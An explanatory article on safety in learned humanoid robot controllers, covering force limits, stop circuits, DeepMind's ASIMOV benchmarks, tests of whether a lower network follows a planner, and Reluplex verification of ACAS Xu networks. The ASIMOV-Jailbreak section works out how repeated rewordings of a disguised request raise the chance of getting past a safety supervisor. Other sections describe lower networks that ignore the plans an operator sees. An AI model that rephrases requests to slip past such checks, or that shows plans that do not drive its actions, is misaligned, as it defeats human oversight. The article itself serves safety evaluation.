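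Motion targets have physical units, which makes them easy to limit. Suppose the targets are joint angles and an engineer wants the elbow to turn no faster than 2 radians per second. At 200 targets per second, each target can differ from the last by at most 0.01 radians. With a forearm 0.4 metres long, the elbow alone can move the hand at no more than 0.8 metres per second. A few lines of code can enforce the 0.01-radian limit, and writing them requires no knowledge of the network that produces the targets.

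An operator can learn almost nothing about the robot's purpose from these joint targets, because an elbow can straighten in the same way to hand over a cup or to knock it off the table. The targets also arrive only milliseconds before the movement. System 0 may depart from them to keep the robot upright, so engineers have to check the joints' actual motion as well.

### The developers' case for learning every layer

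Figure mainly argues that walking and handling objects affect each other. Lifting something changes a robot's balance, and stepping forward changes its reach. Traditional controllers deal with this by separating the two jobs and switching between them, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and then walks again. Figure considers these handovers slow and brittle. It also argues that most humanoid stunts replay motions planned in advance, which fail when an object has moved.

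A network that controls the whole body can use parts of it that nobody assigned to the task. In Figure's video, the robot's hands are full, so it pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot. If separate controllers ran the arms and legs, an engineer would have to think of these movements in advance.

Developers also expect to save work on new tasks and new robots. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes how an earlier version of Helix moved from folding laundry and rearranging packages to loading dishes with "nothing more than new data". Parada says a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

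The argument about balance is convincing against controllers that treat the arms and legs separately, but less so against hand-written control in general, because an engineer can also write one set of equations for the whole body. The developers less often mention a drawback of relying on data. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained the model specifically on every task in its launch video, so each new task may require new recordings, weights and tests.

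### The engineers' case for hand-written layers

Engineers who keep hand-written layers can state what those layers must never do. *SPARK* (2025), a toolkit for safe humanoid control, builds on methods that score how close the robot is to danger and restrict its actions accordingly. These methods include control barrier functions, filters that researchers have proposed for walking robots and applied to humanoid walking, navigation, whole-body movement and preventing collisions between the robot's own limbs.

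Hand-written code is especially well suited to checking for self-collision. A program can work out whether the forearm will strike the thigh from just the joint angles and the robot's fixed dimensions. Learning adds little when the geometry is already known, but it helps much more with a pile of wet dishes, where nobody can write down all the shapes and contacts.

An investigator can also read hand-written code after an accident, though at 200 lines an hour, one engineer would need almost 14 working weeks to read all 109,504 lines. Even then, the engineer might not foresee how all the parts interact, so the old code was probably less predictable in practice than the word "hand-written" suggests. But an engineer could find the line that sets a torque limit, change it and test the result, while a network of 10 million weights has no such line.

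The limits also remain in place when the network above them changes. If a company updates its motor network every month, a separate speed limiter can keep the same code and most of the same test evidence. *SPARK* acknowledges that learning has produced impressive humanoid control, so there is a good case for combining learned control with a separate limiter. It is hard to make a limiter that does not topple the robot, because a humanoid may need to step quickly to avoid a fall, and a limiter that slowed the leg would then cause the fall.

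Gao and colleagues identify a related difficulty in any stack whose layers run at different speeds. The outputs of slow planning and fast correction must stay consistent, and the designer needs a rule for when a new observation justifies replacing an action sequence already under way. Hand-written layers face this problem too, but their replacement rule is explicit, whereas Helix 02 presumably learned much of its rule in training.

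### What the dishwasher video and the factory pilot show

Figure's main evidence is a four-minute video in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen. The robot performs 61 actions, and Figure states that nobody intervened or controlled it remotely. The company believes this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously, and describes its results as "early".

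The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not disclose error rates or how many attempts the recording took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

The number of actions in a run greatly affects the chance of completing it. If each action succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ends the run, the chance of completing all 61 is p^61.

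| Success rate per action | Chance of a complete run | Average attempts per complete run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 23 |
| 99% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 99.8% | 89% | 1.1 |

If Figure filmed 23 attempts, the robot could have failed at one action in twenty and still produced the video. If it filmed only one, the robot is probably much better than that, although one success in one attempt only supports, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 5% for the complete run. The robot can also recover from some mistakes, which makes a complete run more likely than the table indicates. The video is good evidence that Helix 02 can combine walking and handling for several minutes, but a household cannot use it to estimate how often the robot would break something.

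Figure also showed the robot unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a pill out of an organiser, pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe and sorting metal parts. The company published no success rates for these tasks either, and did not report how far the dispensed volumes differed from 5 millilitres.

Infobae reports that Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car required. Google DeepMind published a success rate of 96% and called the work a pilot.

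That is more informative than a video, but it leaves out what counted as one attempt. If an attempt was a whole tray, one tray in 25 went wrong. If it was a single bracket and a tray held ten, only about 66% of trays would be right without a correction. The number of attempts also matters, because with 48 successes in 50 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 94.6% to 97.1%.

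Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% gap to be hard to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. In the same article, Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, describes a trade-off between accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes. Brady also contributed to Gemini Robotics 2, so this caution comes partly from inside the project.

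DeepMind tested version 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. These gains are hard to interpret without the earlier rates, because a 30% improvement could mean a rise from 70% to 91% or from 10% to 13%.

The planner also makes errors. Hansen and Xu tested the ER 2 model on classifying video frames into five stages of a task, from just started to nearly finished, and it chose the correct stage for 57.4% of them. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 30 millilitres per second, that timing error amounts to about 29 millilitres too much or too little.

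All these success rates come from the companies that built the models. An outside laboratory could resolve much of the uncertainty by running the same robot a hundred times in ten unfamiliar kitchens and publishing every failure. It should count requests for help separately from failures because, as Gao and colleagues observe, reducing necessary human assistance can make a robot look more independent while making it less safe.

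### Force limits, stops and learned supervision

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational safety. Semantic safety concerns the meaning of an instruction or a scene, such as whether a child is about to touch an electrical outlet. For physical safety, Pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of a 2025 Ars Technica article, mentions conventional collision avoidance and force limits.

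A force limit can work independently of every network, but it protects people only if the robot also moves slowly enough. If a circuit caps a shoulder motor at 30 newton metres and the arm is stretched out half a metre, the hand can push steadily with at most 60 newtons, but a moving arm can hit much harder. In a simple model that treats the contact as a spring, the peak force is F = v√(mk), where v is the speed, m the moving mass and k the stiffness, so halving the speed halves the force. For a 4-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 316 newtons.

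A separate stop circuit cuts or overrides the motor commands without using the networks. This can make a humanoid fall, as it can other walking robots. A gentler stop depends on a learned component if System 0 has to lower the body. Figure's announcement mentions neither a stop circuit nor a force limit, though the robot may well have both. The company claims that System 0 ensures safe and stable motion, but this describes what it trained the network to do and is not a proven bound.

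DeepMind also uses the planner to stop the robot. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. Because the planner acts before contact, it can catch dangers that a force limit cannot. But DeepMind described a similar feature in version 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and it prohibits using ER 2 for safety-critical work. A factory would still need a conventional sensor and stop circuit around the robot.

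Delay is another reason to keep the final stop close to the motors. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so commands take time to arrive. If detection, transmission and braking together took one second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would come 1.4 metres closer before the robot stopped. The planned stopping distance has to allow for this movement and for a lost connection.

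Version 2.5 also checks the robot's reasoning for hazards while the robot acts. According to Infobae, DeepMind found that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. It is not clear whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If the original rate were 50%, for example, a relative gain of 43% would raise it to 71.5%, while a gain of 43 percentage points would raise it to 93%.

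### ASIMOV and unsafe instructions

A robot can stay within its force limits and still hand a bottle of bleach to a toddler. DeepMind developed the ASIMOV tests for this kind of danger. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the first datasets, which contained questions about images and written scenarios, some of them drawn from real injury reports. Models were scored on how often their judgments of safe or unsafe matched human judgments.

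ASIMOV-2.0, which followed later that year with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covered more kinds of injury and added generated videos and tasks with physical constraints. One injury report describes a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* turned such reports into scenes that change from safe to unsafe, then tested whether models recognised the risk and triggered an intervention. It also trained models to reason about limits that a person writes into the robot's instructions, such as not lifting anything over 5 kilograms. An operator can easily change such a limit, but it works only if the network applies it.

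In July 2026 DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how well the planner supervises the motor model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

The newest set, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. It contains requests that disguise a dangerous action, and DeepMind has released it for anyone to use. Published accounts differ on the results.

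| Account | Gemini 4 Argon as supervisor | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News | 98.8% | 73.5% |

The two pairs of figures may come from different parts of the test or different ways of scoring it. Both show a large improvement, but Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified its figures. UA.News says the test set has 1,500 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the new supervisor failed on about 8 or 18, compared with 270 or roughly 400 for the older model.

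A low failure rate is less reassuring when someone can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 wordings would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If each had a 1.2% chance, that would rise to 70%. Real attempts are not independent, and a robot could lock itself after several refusals. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't test.

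These tests also evaluate the response to a request, not the movement that follows. The supervisor should approve "Bring her the coffee" because the instruction is safe, but the motor network can still spill the coffee in her lap.

The interface between the layers determines where a developer can put a text-based safety check. In Gemini Robotics, a supervisor can examine both the user's request and each worded step that the planner sends to the motor model, so it has a chance to block a dangerous step that follows from a harmless request. Helix 02 passes hidden vectors between its layers, so a text check could cover only the request that enters System 2.

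## Tests of whether the lower network follows the upper network's plan

A supervisor that blocks dangerous steps in the written plan protects people only if the lower network follows that plan. When both layers are learned, this is not guaranteed. The lower network usually also receives the camera images, so it can learn to infer the movement from them and ignore the plan. The robot may then complete its tasks while showing its operator a plan that has no effect on its arms.

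In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lower network follows the upper network's plan by erasing the target positions from a simulated robot's plans. The robot completed just as many tasks as before.

### A planner that outputs waypoints

The team adapted π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the US company Physical Intelligence. In their version, the upper network receives the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position, and outputs up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the number of time steps to get there.

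The lower network has 300 million weights and handles one waypoint at a time. It uses flow matching to refine random noise into a sequence of 32 small actions. The robot carries out as many of these actions as the waypoint's duration specifies, then measures the arm's actual position and starts on the next waypoint.

The lower network can also read the upper network's encoding of the images and the instruction. This lets it correct the movement when a target is slightly off, but also lets it do the task without the waypoint.

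Two properties hold whatever the networks have learned. Every plan is well formed, because the software allows only the right type of value in each slot of a waypoint, and no waypoint can last longer than 32 steps. Neither property ensures that the arm avoids obstacles or goes to the target.

Xie and colleagues built this controller for their experiments. The original π0.5 passes words between its levels, so their result does not show that π0.5's lower level fails to follow the upper level's plans.

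### Erasing the target

The experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites of ten. The researchers replaced each target position with the arm's position at the start of that movement, and ran two tests.

The first test measured how much erasing the target changed the movement. The lower network starts from random noise, so its output varies a little even when its inputs stay the same, and the team used this variation as a baseline. Over 64 movements, with the images, instruction and noise held fixed, erasing the target changed the actions by only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. If new noise typically shifted a movement by 10 millimetres, erasing the target would shift it by 0.06 millimetres.

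The lower network did respond to other inputs. Replacing the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the yardstick, replacing the instruction changed them by 158%, and adding four steps to the duration changed them by 19%.

The second test measured success on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks. The robot succeeded in 91.0% of 500 episodes with the intact plan and in 91.0% with every target erased. An engineer who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that planning and execution worked well together.

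### Why training lets the plan drop out

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup past a vase to a tray. It can safely pass on either side, but in all 1,000 training demonstrations the operator went left, so the plan was always "left" too.

A very simple lower network could compute its direction as

a = w_v·v + w_p·p

where a positive a means left and a negative one right. The plan p is +1 for left and −1 for right, and v is the signal from the image, which is 3 whenever the vase is in view. Training adjusts the weights w_v and w_p to minimise the error (3w_v + w_p − 1)². Any weights with 3w_v + w_p = 1 bring this to zero, including w_p = 0, which ignores the plan completely.

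In this example, gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with both weights at zero and changes w_v three times as fast as w_p because the image signal is three times as strong. It ends at w_v = 0.3 and w_p = 0.1, so the image contributes 0.9 to the output and the plan contributes 0.1. If an operator then changes the plan to "right", the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the robot still goes left. The training error could not have revealed this because the data never contained the plan "right".

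Now suppose that 100 of the demonstrations went to the right, and their plans specified that direction. The weights must also satisfy 3w_v − w_p = −1, and the only solution is w_v = 0 and w_p = 1. The network follows the plan because the image alone no longer determines the direction.

This works only if the choice of route is unrelated to anything else in the image. If the operator went right only when the cup was blue, a larger network could learn to predict the route from the cup's colour.

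Real training data often lack this kind of variety. Xie and colleagues note that a lower network is especially likely to ignore targets when each training situation has only one target. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. This suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because even a few repeated commands would be informative if people had given different commands in the same scene.

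### Giving the plan a stronger path

To make the lower network follow its target more closely, Xie and colleagues first fed the displacement from the arm's current position to the target directly into every layer of the network. The network then relied far too much on the displacement, and success on LIBERO-Long fell to 15%.

In the demonstrations, this displacement is roughly the sum of the actions the network must produce. If the target is 12 centimetres away and the movement takes six steps, the network can output 2 centimetres per step without using the image. This gives a low training error, but the arm then uses the cameras too little to correct itself. All the failures were timeouts.

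The version that worked, normalized goal modulation (NGM), keeps the direct path but restricts it in three ways:

- The path influences only the early, coarse stage of refining the noise into a movement. Its strength is g(t) = (t − 0.2)/0.3, kept between 0 and 1, where t falls as the refinement proceeds. The path is fully open down to t = 0.5 and closed from t = 0.2, so the final adjustments depend more on the image.
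- During training, the program adds random errors to the target but leaves the correct actions unchanged, so the network can't simply divide up the displacement.
- In 15% of training cases, a placeholder replaces the target altogether, so that the network also learns to act without one.

| Measurement on LIBERO-Long | Original path | Direct path, no restrictions | Direct path with NGM |
|---|---|---|---|
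| Effect of erasing the target, relative to new noise | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Response to a changed image, relative to the original path | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success with the intact plan | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Success with the targets erased | 91.0% | about 1% | 88.8% |

The middle column comes from a version with a slower planner, but that planner reached 92.2% with the original path, so the planner's slower speed can't explain the drop to 15%. Across all four suites, NGM raised average success from 95.85% to 98.45%. The team trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary between training runs.

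NGM makes the targets useful, but the robot follows them less closely than the 7.4-point drop might suggest. An erased target is the arm's own position, so an arm that followed the erased plan would stay put and complete almost no tasks. The NGM version still completed 88.8% of them. Training with wrong and missing targets probably contributed to this, because it rewards the network for doing the usual task regardless of the plan. This helps when the planner makes a mistake, but is less helpful when a person has changed the target on purpose.

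The team also tried the controllers on a real two-armed robot, with 60 trials each. The original path succeeded in 46 trials and NGM in 51, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper reports the erasure test only for the simulated robot.

The planner improved more clearly. The first version generated its waypoints one number at a time and took 1,094 milliseconds per plan on the real robot, so the arms were moving only 29% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint at once cut planning time to 125 milliseconds, and the arms then moved 66% of the time. A faster planner can also respond sooner to a person's correction, if the arms follow the new plan.

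### Changing the instruction or the scene

Instructions can lose their influence in the same way as waypoints. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. They changed the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the arrangement of objects.

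Moving the camera reduced the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 94.2% to 15.8%, and a different starting pose reduced it to 6.6%. Rewording the instruction did less harm. It lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points across the models, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5% when the instruction was reworded.

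The small loss could mean that the models understood the new wording or that they barely used the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate stayed almost the same on the suite about picking up different objects and fell sharply only on the long tasks.

They then changed the goal from alphabet soup, which the robot had learned to pick up in that scene, to the tomato sauce nearby. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the models tended to carry out the old task. As in the vase example, the target had always been the same in that scene.

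In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they replaced an instruction about salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. It also grasped at the empty spot when they removed the dressing bottle, and picked up a tin of soup when they put one in the bottle's place. These individual examples don't show how often each error occurs.

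The team also measured success when objects moved. On the suite in which the goal varies, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The models had scored above 90% on the standard tests, whose tasks differ from training only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides good evidence that a model can infer its task from the scene instead of the instruction. The researchers replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and tested π0 with an added method for steering it by language. It still succeeded in 96.2% of the object tasks but only 5.4% of the goal tasks. The ten goal tasks share one scene, so the model can't tell from the image which one the person wants, and a robot that always performed the same task would score 10%.

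More recent models perform better in altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, with 96.2% for changed starting poses and 91.2% for reworded instructions, though changes of viewpoint remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model scored 80.03% overall and 83.86% for reworded instructions, and cautions that the comparison does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. The same caution applies to any score for rewording, because a new wording leaves the goal unchanged and a robot that ignores every instruction can still score well. Testing whether the instruction has any influence requires changing the goal.

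### Correcting a robot in words

The LIBERO results may partly reflect a small training set in which most scenes are paired with only one task. Physical Intelligence has tested real robots whose upper level outputs short subtasks in words, and its results are more encouraging.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with two networks. The upper network reads the person's request and the camera images, and outputs a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". It produces a new command every second, or immediately when the person speaks. The lower network, based on π0, receives this command instead of the original request.

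The team tested the system on clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. Many requests conflicted with what the robot had been trained to do. For example, it had learned to clear everything from the table, but people asked for "only the trash" or "all the yellowish things". People also interrupted the robot while it worked. When someone said "that's not trash", it put back the bowl it had picked up.

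Without a planner, the same kind of lower network didn't respond to corrections and often went back to clearing everything. It could follow short commands but not the longer requests. The short commands may have worked because the team had trained the network on demonstrations divided into skills lasting one to three seconds, each with its own label. A cluttered table allows many next steps, so the label added information that was missing from the image.

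π0.5 performs both steps with one model, which first outputs a subtask and then the actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write this as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

where o stands for the images and joint positions, ℓ for the request, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the actions. The first factor on the right doesn't contain ℓ, so the request can affect the movement only through the subtask. This closes off one way around the plan. The images remain in o, however, so the model could still infer a habitual action from the scene.

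In mock homes new to the robot, the researchers kept the lower step the same and varied the source of its subtasks. The model's own subtasks gave the best results, and those from GPT-4, a general language model with no robot training, gave the worst. If the lower step had ignored the words, the source would have made no difference.

But the second-best version skipped the subtask and gave the request directly to the lower step. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from training on subtasks, even if the robot doesn't generate them while it works. The subtask text on an operator's screen can therefore influence the robot without being essential to what it does.

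Planners can also mark a target in the camera image. In *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the planner draws a crosshair on the object to pick up and a box around the place to put it. During training, the lower network also has to report the coordinates of the marks, so that it doesn't learn to ignore them. Average success on 24 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 48.8% to 53.8%. A network that can report where the crosshair is may still reach elsewhere, so a tester should also move the crosshair to a different object and see where the hand goes. A person can also use the marks to direct the robot, and in one task with an egg carton, the user chose the location.

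### What a person needs to test before relying on a plan

A readable plan gives a person control over a robot only if changing the plan changes the motion accordingly. Otherwise, someone who replaces "pass on the right" with "pass on the left" changes only the text, and the logged plan is misleading after an accident because it contains a reason that did not affect the movement.

The direct test is to start the robot repeatedly from the same state, in the same scene, with two different plans that are both feasible. For the vase, a tester could compute

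F = P(left | plan says left) − P(left | plan says right)

where each P is the share of runs in which the robot goes left. A robot that always follows the plan scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. If it goes left in 49 of 50 runs with the first plan and 47 of 50 with the second, F is 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04, so the operator has almost no control over the route, even if all 100 runs reach the tray.

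At least one of the plans used in the test should conflict with the robot's usual behavior, and another should require it to stay still. The tester also has to check where the robot goes, because a large change in motion doesn't show that it followed the plan. The unrestricted direct path in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* responded strongly to the target but failed most of its tasks. The tester should therefore also check that the robot still succeeds with its normal plans and reacts when an object moves.

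None of the published tests quite shows whether a lower network would follow a changed plan. Erasing a waypoint shows whether the robot depends on it, but not whether the robot would go to a different one. Changing "soup" to "tomato sauce" in the instruction tests whether the robot follows the instruction, but there is no separate plan in between. The Hi Robot trials come closest because the requests changed what the robot did with the same objects, but they tested both networks together.

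In a controller such as Helix 02, engineers could run the test on hidden vectors by recording the vector from one request and inserting it during another.

Designers don't want the lower network to follow the plan exactly. If a waypoint is 2 centimetres to one side of a cup, the lower network should use the camera to correct the grasp, but it shouldn't pick up a different cup. Someone has to decide in advance how far the motion may depart from the plan.

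### Separating bad plans from bad execution

An engineer can't tell from a single success rate which network to improve. Shi and colleagues therefore used two scores. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene, and separately counted how many objects ended up in the right place. Hi Robot's commands were over 40% more accurate on average than those of GPT-4o, a general model that at one point issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

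The team also had an expert give the commands in place of the upper network. The lower network then performed almost flawlessly, so most of the failures came from the upper network's commands. This comparison works only if the lower network follows its commands. If it ignored them, the expert's better commands would change nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the upper network was already good enough.

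Suppose an evaluator checks 100 commands and sorts them as follows.

| | Motion matches the command | Motion does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Command is right | 72 | 8 |
| Command is wrong | 15 | 5 |

The planner gave the wrong command 20 times out of 100, and the lower network departed from the planner's command 13 times. The lower network correctly carried out 72 of the 80 right commands, so with a perfect planner it would probably carry out about 90 of 100. A perfect lower network with the same planner would get only 80 right, so the planner is the better one to improve first.

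The five cases at the bottom right need a closer look because the robot may have done what the person wanted despite a wrong command. That would raise its success rate and hide two errors: the upper network's wrong command and the lower network's failure to follow it.

In the π0.5 experiments, the model's own subtasks worked better than a human expert's, perhaps because training had adapted them to what the lower step could do. Engineers who replace either network therefore need to measure both levels again.

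Some controllers can partly distinguish planning failures from execution failures while they run. The planner by Park and colleagues predicts the scene that should follow each subgoal. The robot can compare this prediction with the actual scene at the next keyframe, which the software identifies from the gripper opening or closing. If the scene matches every prediction and the task still fails, the plan was probably wrong. If the spoon is still on the table after "pick up spoon", the execution probably failed, although the planner may have chosen a spoon that the arm couldn't reach.

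The keyframe only determines when to check. The robot also needs a camera or touch reading to catch a missed grasp like the one Gao and colleagues describe. To sort failures later, engineers need a log of the command, the movement and that reading for every step.

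## Checking a neural network that steers aircraft away from collisions

If a network is small and has few inputs, engineers can sometimes formally verify it as well as measure its success rate. Researchers have practised this for years on the networks of an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved most of the properties they checked on the networks alone, but later work showed that the networks could steer an aircraft into a near-collision.

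ACAS Xu sits between the mission planner, which sets the route, and the flight controller, which moves the control surfaces. Once a second, it compares the position and speed of its own aircraft (the "ownship") with those of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder") and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (stay on course), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second). It is a decision function because it scores all five advisories and picks the best.

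### A table too large for the aircraft

Engineers computed the original scores by dynamic programming rather than by training. They first modelled an encounter by giving the probability of each next situation for each possible action. Dynamic programming then worked backwards from later situations to earlier ones, producing a table of 120 million situations with five scores each.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers cut it down by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a version under 120 megabytes, which they considered small enough to run on older ones.

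They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so they replaced it with 45 small networks. A fixed rule selects one according to the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The selected network takes in the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs five scores.

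Even a small error in a score can change the advice. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at −10.0 and clear of conflict at −10.2, and the system issues the advisory with the higher score. A network that outputs −10.15 and −10.05 is off by only 0.15 on each score, but the advice changes to clear of conflict. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% without it.

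This fix weakened the penalties that designers add to ACAS Xu's scores to tune it while it runs, for instance to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. Suppose the table gives clear of conflict −9 and strong right −10. A penalty of 2 lowers clear of conflict to −11, so the aircraft keeps turning. If training has pushed the network's scores apart to −8 and −11, the same penalty doesn't change the advisory. The team fixed this by including the penalties when working out which advisory the network should learn to prefer.

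In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counted equally, that would mean 1,451 near-collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference that chance could easily produce. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

Engineers could compare the networks with the table at all 120 million points, an advantage they lack with most learned components. But this comparison did not cover how the networks behave between those points, where aircraft also fly.

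### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a method for proving properties over whole ranges of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks they checked have six hidden layers of 50 units, or about 13,000 weights each. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number b, then outputs f = max(0, b). This function is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and has two cases:

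- active: b ≥ 0 and f = b;
- inactive: b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

Each case is linear, so once a program has chosen a case for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether any values satisfy them all.

To check a property, an engineer writes the permitted inputs as constraints and adds a constraint that the output violates the property. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds for every permitted input. Any solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input.

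With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so a program cannot try them all. Reluplex postpones the choice between cases. It starts with tentative values and allows a unit's b and f to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only if it has repaired the same unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often rules out one of a unit's cases without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

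### A proof by hand

An invented network with three units shows why one split can be enough. Its inputs x and z each lie between 0 and 1, and its output y is the score for clear of conflict:

h₁ = max(0, x − z)

h₂ = max(0, z − x)

h₃ = max(0, x + z − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

To prove that y always stays below 1.5, the program searches for an input with y ≥ 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1. That limit alone would allow y to reach 3, so it doesn't show whether y can reach 1.5, and the program splits on the first unit.

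Suppose the first unit is active:

1. Then x ≥ z and h₁ = x − z.
2. Since z − x is now zero or negative, h₂ = 0.
3. To reach y ≥ 1.5 with h₁ at most 1, h₃ must be at least 0.5, so the third unit is active and h₃ = x + z − 1.
4. Adding up gives y = (x − z) + (x + z − 1) = 2x − 1.
5. But x is at most 1, so y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

If the first unit is inactive, the same steps with x and z swapped give y = 2z − 1, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every permitted input. The proof required checking two cases instead of the eight possible combinations.

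If the property had been that y stays below 0.8, the search would have found an input such as x = 1 and z = 0.5, where y = 1.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, six of which appear here. In their version of the networks, the lowest score is the best.

| Situation and required output | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
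| The same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or another weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

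The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may give the worst score to "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. It was hard to write down what the network should do, even with five well-understood inputs.

The counterexample in the last row showed that the network really did disagree with the table, and the disagreement had also appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

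They also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. At three of five test points, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.1 did not alter it. At the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter the advice.

Reluplex produced all these results with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. The program measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a sound proof.

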